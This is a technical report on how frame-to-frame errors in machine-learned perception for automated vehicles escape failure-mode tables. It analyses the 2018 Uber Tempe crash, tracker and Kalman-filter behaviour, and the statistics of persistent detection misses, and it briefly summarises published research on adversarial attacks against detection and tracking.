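# Time-dependent failures of machine-learned perception that failure tables miss

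## What is a failure table, and what does a perception system do from frame to frame?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing, before a product goes into use, the ways each of its parts could fail and the effects of each failure. A United States military standard first described the method in 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*). The analysis produces a worksheet with one failure mode per row, called a failure table in this report. NASA applies the same procedure to software, analyzing software components instead of hardware.

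Perception software in an automated vehicle fits awkwardly into a table of single failures. The software, now mostly neural networks trained on labelled examples, turns sensor data into a list of the objects around the vehicle many times a second. Some failures can't be seen in any single list. For example, a pedestrian may appear in one list and be missing from the next, a correct report may come too late, or the vehicle may keep switching between stopping and going.

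### How a failure table works

An analyst fills in a row from left to right. For a headlight switch, the *function* is to turn the lights on and off. A *failure mode* is a way the part could fail to perform that function; in an example from Barsalou, the switch sticks in the on position in cold weather. The *effect* is what the customer notices, perhaps a flat battery in the morning. The *cause* is what brings about the failure mode, such as grease that stiffens in the cold. The *controls* are existing measures that prevent the cause or catch the failure before it reaches the customer, such as a test in a cold chamber. These definitions follow in substance those in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Failure Mode, Effects Analysis* (2005). The worksheet in NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) splits the effect into three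 columns, for the part, the next level up and the whole system.

Whether an event counts as a cause or an effect depends on which part of the system the analyst is studying. A cracked lens is a failure mode for the lens maker and a cause of failure for the camera maker. For the perception team, it is one of the possible causes of a bad image.

Each row then gets three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect is; on the Indian scale a 10 is a threat to safety that comes without warning, and a 9 the same threat with a warning. Occurrence (O) is how often the cause leads to the failure, from fewer than 10 in a million items for a 1 to more than 100,000 in a million for a 10. The standards name the third rating (D) "detection", and a high value is bad: 10 means that the controls cannot catch the failure, 1 that they almost certainly will. In perception work a detection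 is something else altogether, an object that the software reports, so "detectability" is the safer name for the rating. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

The risk priority number lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team works on the failures with the highest numbers first. Scales differ between organisations, so it helps to check them before comparing two tables. Goddard rates from 1 to 5, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection score on which 10 is the failure most likely to be caught, which would make easily caught failures look riskier.

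The RPN has a well-known defect because its factors are ordinal, as the trade magazine Quality Digest (2020) points out. They are ranks, so a severity of 10 is not twice a severity of 5 in any useful sense. Multiplying them lets a low rank offset a high one. Barsalou compares a failure rated 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detectability with one rated 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, though the first threatens life and customers would hardly notice the second.

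Under the Indian standard, teams deal with this by addressing severities of 9 and 10 first. The car industry went further in 2019, when its American and German standards bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with a ranking called action priority (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up the three ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity and the least to detectability, and finds a priority of high, medium or low. Barsalou's life-threatening failure is ranked high and the trivial one low. The team must either make an improvement for a high row or justify in writing why the present controls are enough, but a low row requires neither. The change may affect the order of work more than the amount. In a simulation of 10,000 combinations of ratings, Barsalou found no difference between the number of actions required for high and medium rows and the number required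 by an RPN threshold of 100.

Such a table stays at a manageable length because the analyst assumes that failure modes occur one at a time and that all inputs to the item are within specification. Both ground rules are in NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's draft *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. An analyst studying a spacecraft's radio, for example, assumes that the signal from the ground station is within specification. In the 2024 guideline, failure modes are also "single events not event sequences". If a part behaves differently at launch and in cruise, the analyst lists the failure mode twice.

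This is sensible because a system with 200 failure modes has 200 rows but 19,900 pairs of failure modes, and the number of possible sequences has no limit. The rules allow some chains of events, since one failure mode may appear in the table as the cause of another. But they leave out failures that do harm only in combination, and Barsalou counts this omission among the method's weaknesses.

### Three rows for a pedestrian detector

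The rows below show what a table for a pedestrian detector might look like. They are illustrative, and the ratings are invented.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the vehicle | Current controls | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pedestrian | Small figure (a child), fog | Does not brake | Tests on labelled images; second sensor | 10 | 6 | 5 | 300 |
| Wrong class: reports a signpost | Person standing still among street furniture | Expects the object to stay put and passes close | Tests on labelled images | 10 | 3 | 7 | 210 |
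| Wrong position: one metre too far from the lane | Poor distance estimate from a single camera | Leaves too little room | Comparison with surveyed positions | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |

All three would rank as high under action priority. The causes in the top row are realistic. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes tests in which a pedestrian detector failed systematically on children. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, it consistently missed them. It also reported some adults late. A late report has no obvious place among these rows, although the Indian standard's list of typical failure modes includes a few about timing. The detector did find the adult, but the car had travelled further by then.

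The ratings are harder to defend. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out an FMEA of a vehicle camera but left out the risk ratings because they had no reference data to assign credible ones. For a learned detector, even the unit is unclear, because the occurrence scale counts failures per million items and an item could be a frame, a pedestrian or a journey. If it is a frame (one sensor snapshot and the perception output computed from it), a detector that runs ten times a second could get the best rating, fewer than 10 errors per million frames, and still make an error about every three hours. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the errors come one at a time or several in a row, and the table has no column for this.

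### One pedestrian, many frames

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car's camera takes ten frames a second. Between frames, the car moves 1.4 metres and the woman, at an ordinary walking pace, moves 14 centimetres.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design stage by stage. Specialised modules run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. The camera records an image, and the detector searches it and reports, for example, a pedestrian at a certain position, usually with a confidence score. In its simplest form, the detector processes each image without using any information from earlier ones.

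A single image does not show an object's velocity, and two images give only a poor estimate. If each reported position can be off by 20 centimetres either way, the woman's velocity calculated from two successive frames could be anywhere from 2.6 metres a second backwards to 5.4 forwards. So a tracker links the detections of one object across many frames into a track, and estimates the velocity from the whole series. The tracker is the first stage in the line that keeps information from earlier frames. It also needs rules for how many detections are required to start a track, and how long to keep one when no new detection arrives.

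A prediction model then forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Traditional models use a map and the road users' past paths (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025), so they depend on the tracker's memory. If the tracker has only just started following a pedestrian, the model has almost no past path to extrapolate from. The planner uses the forecasts to choose a path for the car, and many planners also carry over part of their previous choice, which gives the system a second form of memory. The controller turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

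The car follows only the start of each planned path before the software computes a new one. *Beyond Self-Play* (2026) describes the usual procedure in a traffic simulator. The software computes a sequence of control commands, executes only the first, updates the history of the scene and runs everything again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. A plan that covers several seconds may therefore be used for only a tenth of a second.

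The loop closes when the car moves. *AROLA* (2026), a software design for small-scale racing cars, also closes the loop where steering and motor signals reach the hardware. The car is now nearer to the woman and perhaps slower, so the camera takes its next image from a position that depends partly on the last command. The car's speed also carries over from one frame to the next, and software cannot reset it instantly.

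A few symbols make the structure plain. Let $x_t$ be the sensor data in frame $t$, $d_t$ the detections, $m_t$ everything the software carries forward (tracks, the previous plan) and $u_t$ the command to the vehicle. Then

$$d_t = f(x_t), \qquad m_t = g(m_{t-1}, d_t), \qquad u_t = h(m_t),$$

and $x_{t+1}$ depends in turn on where $u_t$ has taken the car. The detections depend on the current frame alone. The command depends, through $m_t$, on every detection since the drive began, though old ones usually fade. In an open-loop evaluation, where engineers score the outputs on recorded data, the last link is missing, because the next frame is already on the disk whatever the software decides. *Closing the Loop* (2025) takes up the question that this raises, whether better scores on recordings mean better driving.

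The line of modules has been the predominant design since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a shift away from this design, decisive by 2024–2025, to single end-to-end networks that turn sensor data into driving commands and take in several seconds of driving history. Such a network still has a memory, but it may have no track that an engineer could inspect and no separate tracker that could have its own rows in a failure table.

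### Faults, inaccurate outputs and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a *fault* is a defect, an *error* is the wrong internal state that the defect produces once it becomes active, and a *failure* occurs when the error spreads until the system no longer delivers correct service. A dead pixel is a fault. Ceccarelli and Secci's table lists faults of this kind (broken lenses, ice, condensation) and gives their effects only on the image, which is either altered or absent. To find out how an altered image affects driving, they had to go beyond the table and feed damaged images to six object detectors and to a simulated driving agent that acts on successive frames.

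A detector may miss a child in fog even though no part is broken and the network runs exactly as its developers built it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates insufficient performance from random hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. It classes a learned sign detector's false positives and false negatives as insufficient performance. In the car industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards from insufficient performance or an incomplete specification.

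A single frame can show that an output is inaccurate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) defines a misperception without reference to time, as an input $x$ for which the perception component's output, $C(x)$, differs from the true answer $y$.

A hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, may arise only from a pattern of errors across several frames. Suppose a woman is 40 metres ahead of a car that travels 42 metres in three seconds. The detector finds her in 20 of the 30 frames recorded in that time, and the tracker starts a track only after three detections in a row. If the ten misses all come at the beginning, the track starts after 1.3 seconds, with about 22 metres to go, and hard braking on a dry road can still stop the car. If the detector misses every third frame, the track never starts and the car reaches her within the three seconds.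 Real trackers mostly have more forgiving rules, but the example shows how the same detection rate, two thirds, can lead to different outcomes. Under the failure table's ground rules, each miss in the fatal pattern is examined with everything else in order. It then looks harmless, because a tracker that already follows a pedestrian can bridge a gap of one frame. An engineer who judges each output alone can therefore miss the hazard.

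## What went wrong in the 2018 Tempe crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving software, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres a second) with one operator behind the wheel. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

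### Labels and predicted paths

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the recorded data from Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes in the label the software gave Herzberg and in the path it predicted for her. The first label came from the radar and all later ones from the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

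| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No |
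| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Yes |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, but some of the rows look harmless on their own. At 2.5 seconds, for example, the label is "bicycle" for a woman pushing a bicycle, and the path is normal for a cyclist. In the terms of the previous section, the system's performance was insufficient, though it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

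At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that plan to work. The software still did not recognise that she was crossing. It classified her as a bicycle and predicted a path in the car's own lane because that was where she now was.

### Why the prediction kept starting over

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already found it. The goal depended on the object's label. For example, the software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software left the earlier positions out of the new prediction.

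A simplified formula shows the effect. Let $\ell_t$ be the label in frame $t$, $z_t$ the object's position, and $s$ the frame in which the current label began. Then

$$\text{path}_t = P\big(\text{goal}(\ell_t),\ z_s, \dots, z_t\big).$$

Right after the label changes, $s = t$ and the software has only one position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity, so the path went back to "static" at 4.2 and 2.6 seconds. When the label held for another 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the software had enough history to predict a path along the left lane. From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds the label changed repeatedly, and the prediction started over several times.

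The system kept tracking Herzberg until the crash, according to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its measurements would have shown her walking steadily across the road, but the software did not use them together.

The label "other" caused a further problem. Uber's engineers assigned no goal to objects with this label, because the general direction of an unknown object is also unknown. The software treated such an object's current position as fixed and counted it as a possible obstacle only if that position lay directly in the car's path. This rule is sensible for a box lying on the road, but it meant that the software would not react to someone walking until she was already in front of the car.

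### The last chance to stop

Uber had limited automatic braking in two ways. The car could slow by at most 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), and the braking could build up by at most 5 m/s² each second, a jerk limit of 5 m/s³. Full braking therefore took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to arrive. Starting from 20 metres a second, the car would travel

$$20 \times 1.4 - \tfrac{1}{6} \times 5 \times 1.4^3 \approx 25.7 \text{ m}$$

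during the build-up and slow to 15.1 metres a second. The rest of the stop would take

$$\frac{15.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16.3 \text{ m},$$

which makes 42 metres in all. At 20 metres a second the car covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the last chance to stop within the limits came about 2.1 seconds before impact. The recorded speeds put it slightly earlier, at about 2.2 seconds. The car had begun to slow for a planned right turn, so it was a little closer to Herzberg than a constant speed would imply.

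At that moment, the software had been classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle for about 0.4 seconds and predicted a path along the next lane, which did not require braking. It detected the danger one second later.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where the car could avoid a collision only by braking beyond either limit. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software would check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator would take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently.

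Action suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent the collision, the software would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert sounded, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

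The lost second of braking may have mattered less on its own than it seems. Even if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same jerk limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph because the brakes would not have reached full force by then.

Harder braking could have made a much larger difference, even that late. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on, and the NTSB published the results. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors,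 so the real result might have been worse. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, supports the general finding, as the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed several parts of the system:

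- The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could get the goal of crossing the road.
- Action suppression was gone, and the car could brake hard to soften an impact it could not prevent.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on during automated driving.

Uber had also improved the detection of pedestrians and bicycles, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. Some of these changes alone would have made a considerable difference. For instance, with the new jerk limit and the same maximum braking, the stopping distance would have fallen from 42 to 32 metres, and the car could have started braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact, rather than 2.1, and still stopped in time.

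Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before that impact and prevented the crash.

This is good evidence for the new software as a whole, although it comes from the company that wrote it. It is poor evidence for the tracking fix, because Uber changed the detection, the goals and the treatment of history together. Also, if the new software labelled Herzberg correctly from 4.5 seconds onwards and the label held, the new rule for handling label changes was not used after that point. A test of that rule would run the old software with the same flickering labels and change only how it treats the history.

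### Did Uber simply forget about jaywalkers?

A popular explanation of the crash is that Uber omitted a requirement to handle pedestrians outside crosswalks. Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still quotes an account that attributes the wrong labels to software that "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

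Both of the NTSB's technical accounts describe software that could label someone a pedestrian in the middle of a block but could not give that person the goal of crossing. It might still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity, as long as the label "pedestrian" held. Both accounts also state that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. That wording can suggest, contrary to the rest of the accounts, that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

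Brad Templeton (2019), in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, corrected his earlier reporting on this point. He argues that the missing goal played no role in the crash because the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, so a pedestrian's goal could not have mattered. In his view, the real technical error was that the software discarded her past movement. Such cars misclassify objects all the time, and tracking is supposed to make up for these errors.

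Templeton is right that adding the missing goal to the old software, with the labels unchanged, would not have helped Herzberg. But forgetting does not seem to explain everything else in the timeline. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, the label stayed "other" and the predicted path stayed static. The rule for unknown objects would have produced that prediction whether or not the software remembered anything. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds, the label stayed "bicycle", so the software had over a second to build up a new history. Herzberg must have walked well over a metre towards the car's lane in that time, yet the software kept predicting that she would follow the left lane. The lane-following goal apparently outweighed the sensor measurements.

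A longer tracking history might have changed the predicted path. By 2.5 seconds before impact, the lidar had tracked the pedestrian for 2.7 seconds and about four metres of sideways movement, which is hard to reconcile with a vehicle keeping to its lane. It is unclear whether Uber's prediction software would have given that movement enough weight. The NTSB's analysis lists three reasons together for the wrong path: the software did not identify her as a pedestrian, it dropped the history when labels changed, and it had no goal to assign to a jaywalker. The first two fit the timeline much better than the third.

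A broader version of the missing-requirement argument holds up better. Uber could have required the software to predict the path of anything moving across the road, whatever its label. That requirement would have ruled out both discarding the history and treating moving "other" objects as static. Uber could also have foreseen the need for it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and operator training covered jaywalkers.

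### The operator

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She failed to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last such glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds, almost exactly the period in which the software was getting Herzberg's path wrong.

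The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had done little to address this problem. The company had phased out the second operator in autumn 2017, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat. The investigators listed two further factors: the pedestrian crossed while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak. In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of who was responsible for what.

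Templeton agrees with this order of blame. He argues that every test car has flaws that would lead to a crash if nobody were watching, so blaming the flaws means blaming road testing. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for a test programme, but it is less reassuring for cars without an operator, where the software has to cope with its own wrong labels.

An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, which looks cautious. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes at 0.92 g, the hardest braking the police thought possible there. But such a stop needs only about 22 metres, which the car covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed, so she could have started braking about a second later than the estimate implies. Uber's design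 relied on her to brake in time, but her first alert about the danger came 0.2 seconds before impact.

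## How does a flickering detection spoil a track?

In Tempe, Uber's tracker followed Herzberg until the crash, but the prediction software discarded her earlier positions. A tracker can itself lose an object's history if the detector misses the object for too long or reports it in the wrong place. A few bad frames may do no harm or may undo a second of tracking, depending on when they occur and whether they occur in a row.

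### The steps of tracking

Most trackers use a method called tracking by detection. The steps below follow *TrackShield* (2026), a paper on defending trackers against attacks:

1. Predict where each existing track should be in the new frame.
2. Compare the predictions with the new detections and pair them up.
3. Update each paired track with its detection.
4. Start a new track from each detection left over.
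5. Keep tracks that have no detection for a while, then delete them.

In step 2, many trackers ignore any detection too far from the prediction. Engineers call this gating. The gate is wide for a new track, whose predictions are uncertain, and narrow for an established one.

Since a single detection may be a false alarm, a new track is tentative at first. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test, the "M of N" rule, under which the tracker confirms a track only after M matches in the last N frames, for example three in the last five. When a confirmed track has no match in a frame, the tracker lets it "coast", moving it at its last estimated velocity and increasing its uncertainty.

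The settings for confirming and deleting tracks vary a good deal. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track once it is half a second old and has five matches. It deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a match and an unconfirmed one after 0.2 seconds.

### How the velocity estimate builds up

The tracker usually estimates velocity with a Kalman filter. The filter keeps an estimated position $p$ and velocity $v$ for each track, together with the variance $a$ of the position, the variance $c$ of the velocity and the covariance $b$ between them. For an object moving along a line at a steady speed, with a time $\Delta t$ between frames, the prediction (marked with bars) is

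$$\bar p = p + v\,\Delta t, \qquad \bar v = v,$$

$$\bar a = a + 2b\,\Delta t + c\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \bar b = b + c\,\Delta t, \qquad \bar c = c.$$

Then a detection arrives at position $z$. If $R$ is the variance of the detector's position errors, the filter computes the surprise $r$ and its expected variance $s$, and corrects both estimates:

$$r = z - \bar p, \qquad s = \bar a + R,$$

$$p = \bar p + \frac{\bar a}{s}\,r, \qquad v = \bar v + \frac{\bar b}{s}\,r.$$

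The uncertainties shrink at the same time:

$$a = \Big(1-\frac{\bar a}{s}\Big)\bar a, \qquad b = \Big(1-\frac{\bar a}{s}\Big)\bar b, \qquad c = \bar c - \frac{\bar b^2}{s}.$$

These are the one-dimensional form of Gammelli and colleagues' equations, without the process noise they add at each prediction to allow for changes in speed. With process noise, the uncertainty would fall less than it does in the example below.

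In this example, a woman crosses the road at 1.4 metres a second, and the detector runs ten times a second. The filter is set for position errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so $R = 0.01$. Its initial velocity estimate is zero, as in the baseline tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), with a standard deviation of 1 metre a second. Every reported position is exactly right, so any remaining error is the filter's lag.

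By the second frame she has walked 14 centimetres, but the filter predicted no movement. So $r = 0.14$, $s = 0.03$ and $\bar b = 0.1$, and the estimated velocity becomes $(0.1/0.03) \times 0.14 \approx 0.47$ metres a second. Repeating the calculation gives the following values.

| Detections so far | Estimated velocity (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | Predicted walk in the next 2 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
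| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.11 | 2.8 |

Suppose the detector misses her in the next three frames. The track coasts, and when she reappears, the predicted position is about 1.4 centimetres behind her. The filter then continues normally.

It is much worse if the tracker deletes her track and starts a new one, because the estimated velocity then drops from 1.38 metres per second to zero, and the estimate needs five detections to get back to within 10% of the true value. If the track restarts after every third detection, the estimate never rises above 0.93, and the two-second forecast always falls at least 90 centimetres short.

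A jump in the reported position can be harmless or serious, depending on the track's age. Suppose the detector places the pedestrian 30 centimetres too close to the kerb in one frame. On the eleventh detection, this error lowers her estimated velocity from 1.39 to 1.25 metres a second, which hardly matters. On the third, it lowers the estimate from 0.93 to −0.07, so she appears to be standing still. Both jumps would pass a gate that accepts 99% of genuine detections. The gate would reject a one-metre jump on the eleventh detection. The tracker would then coast for one frame and start a tentative track at the wrong position, but that track would disappear unless the error was repeated.

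A tracker can absorb a lot of noise in an established track, but it may amplify errors that arrive early or look like motion. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of an error that looked like motion. The detector's box around a stationary vehicle shook from frame to frame, and the software forecast that the vehicle would merge into traffic. In another example from the paper, a flickering box caused the tracker to pair detections wrongly and compute an abnormal velocity.

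### Why detections flicker

Detectors typically score each candidate object and report only those that score above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian's score drifts between 0.52 and 0.48, her detection appears and disappears although the score barely changes.

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) also found larger drops, reported in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*. They ran detectors on 73 videos and looked for frames where an object's score fell briefly between two good frames. This happened in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. The count slightly overstates missed detections at a threshold of 0.5, because it includes some frames with scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

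About 60 to 70% of the drops had a visible cause, such as motion blur, occlusion or a cluttered background. Another 20 to 30% came from the design of the detectors, which divide the image among preset "anchor" boxes. When an object moves or grows, responsibility for detecting it passes from one anchor to a neighbouring one, and both may give it a low score around the handover. The researchers confirmed this by shifting and rescaling single images in small steps. They attributed the low scores to the training procedure, which counts an anchor as a correct example if it overlaps the object by 50.1% but not if it overlaps by 49.9%. Replacing this cutoff with a gradual transition removed most of these drops. Detectors without anchors don't have this fault, though a threshold on the score can still make their output flicker.

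A detection can flicker when an object is hidden very briefly. In *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a network that processes each frame separately and loses a pedestrian behind a tree. Other causes, according to Wang and colleagues, are sensor noise, slight changes in the scene, and computations that are not exactly repeatable, which may give slightly different output even for identical input.

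Disagreement between sensors is another cause. Many vehicles have separate camera and lidar detectors and a module that merges their lists of objects. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) uses this arrangement as its basic example. The lists can differ considerably. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) compares several detectors on one frame of a street scene. A strong lidar network missed a partly hidden car. A simpler lidar detector found that car but also reported several objects that did not exist, while a camera network found every car but placed them inaccurately. If the merged list relies on the lidar in one frame and the camera in the next, a car's position may jump even though neither detector's output has changed much.

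### Why the miss rate does not determine the hazard rate

Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 5% of frames, and that ten misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses ten given frames in a row is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}.$$

Now suppose that misses persist, so that after each missed frame the probability of missing the next is 0.9. The overall miss rate can still be 5%, if a miss follows a successful detection only about once in 190 frames. But the probability of ten misses becomes

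$$0.05 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 0.019,$$

or about 2%. At ten frames a second, with a pedestrian always in view, a gap of ten frames or more would begin about every 52 seconds. With independent misses, it would begin about once in 34,000 years.

A run of this length is a realistic concern. In a scenario from Salvi and colleagues, the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With the figures above, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is about 1.3% if misses persist and negligible if they are independent.

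Most of the evidence on the persistence of real detectors' errors is indirect. Motro and Ghosh describe detections at nearby times as "highly correlated", because the detector sees nearly the same object in nearly the same surroundings, but they give no correlation coefficient. In one example, their simpler lidar detector lost a distant car for three frames and then found it again. Suppose the tracker had given this car a 99.9% probability of existing. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, that probability drops to 11% after three misses. If it allows for persistence, the probability is still 87.5%, so the tracker is more likely to match the next detection to the old track.

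They then built persistence into a tracker, which should improve tracking if real errors persist, and tested it on ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles. They measured tracking with MOTA, a score out of 100 that falls with misses, false detections and mixed-up identities. Allowing for persistent misses raised MOTA only from 86.4 to 86.6 with the strong lidar network and from 73.4 to 74.7 with the simpler detector. Allowing for persistent false detections raised it much more, from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7 respectively.

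This suggests that false detections persist strongly, for instance where a signpost and a bicycle together look like a car. The result for misses is less clear. Occlusion is probably a major cause of long gaps, and the tracker accounted for it separately, so the new feature may have had little left to explain.

The single-frame drops that Hosoya and colleagues studied are the opposite extreme. A real detector probably has many short drops and a few long gaps, and the long gaps account for most of the risk. If nine tenths of the misses in the example were isolated and one tenth came in persistent runs, the probability of ten in a row would still be about 0.2%, roughly twenty billion times higher than if misses were independent. For this reason, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates misses with a two-state chain like the one above,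 instead of drawing each frame independently.

### How many bad frames does it take?

Research on attacks gave an early answer. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a tracker with settings recommended for 30 frames a second, which confirmed a track after six frames and deleted it after 60 without a match. An attacker trying to erase a car from the tracker's output by hiding it from the detector would have to succeed in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98%, or 59 frames in 60. Even at that rate, the attacker would hide the car for 60 frames in a row only about 36% of the time if frames were independent.

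Moving a detection spoils a track far more effectively than removing it. In one attack, an altered patch of the image suppresses the true box around a car and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept. The track takes on a false sideways velocity and drifts away from the car. When the true box returns, it no longer matches the car's track.

The attack took two to three frames on average across 20 video clips, and with three altered frames it succeeded nearly every time. Hiding the car for the same three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. With these settings, the false track could survive for two seconds after the attack ended, and the real car would be missing for 0.2 seconds while the tracker confirmed a new track.

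The attackers altered the frames digitally and put each false box where it would do the most damage. Ordinary detector errors would rarely land in such damaging positions. Still, the experiment shows that a tracker that can tolerate 59 missing frames may fail after three misleading ones.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated what happens to the car itself when errors are inserted into a lidar detector's output. A simple tracker passed the results to rule-based controllers for cruise control and emergency braking. Without the errors, there were no reported collisions in 720 runs of highway following, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins and encounters with parked vehicles.

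When the vehicle ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds in highway traffic, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle was detected again, because the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the gap to the vehicle ahead fell below one metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

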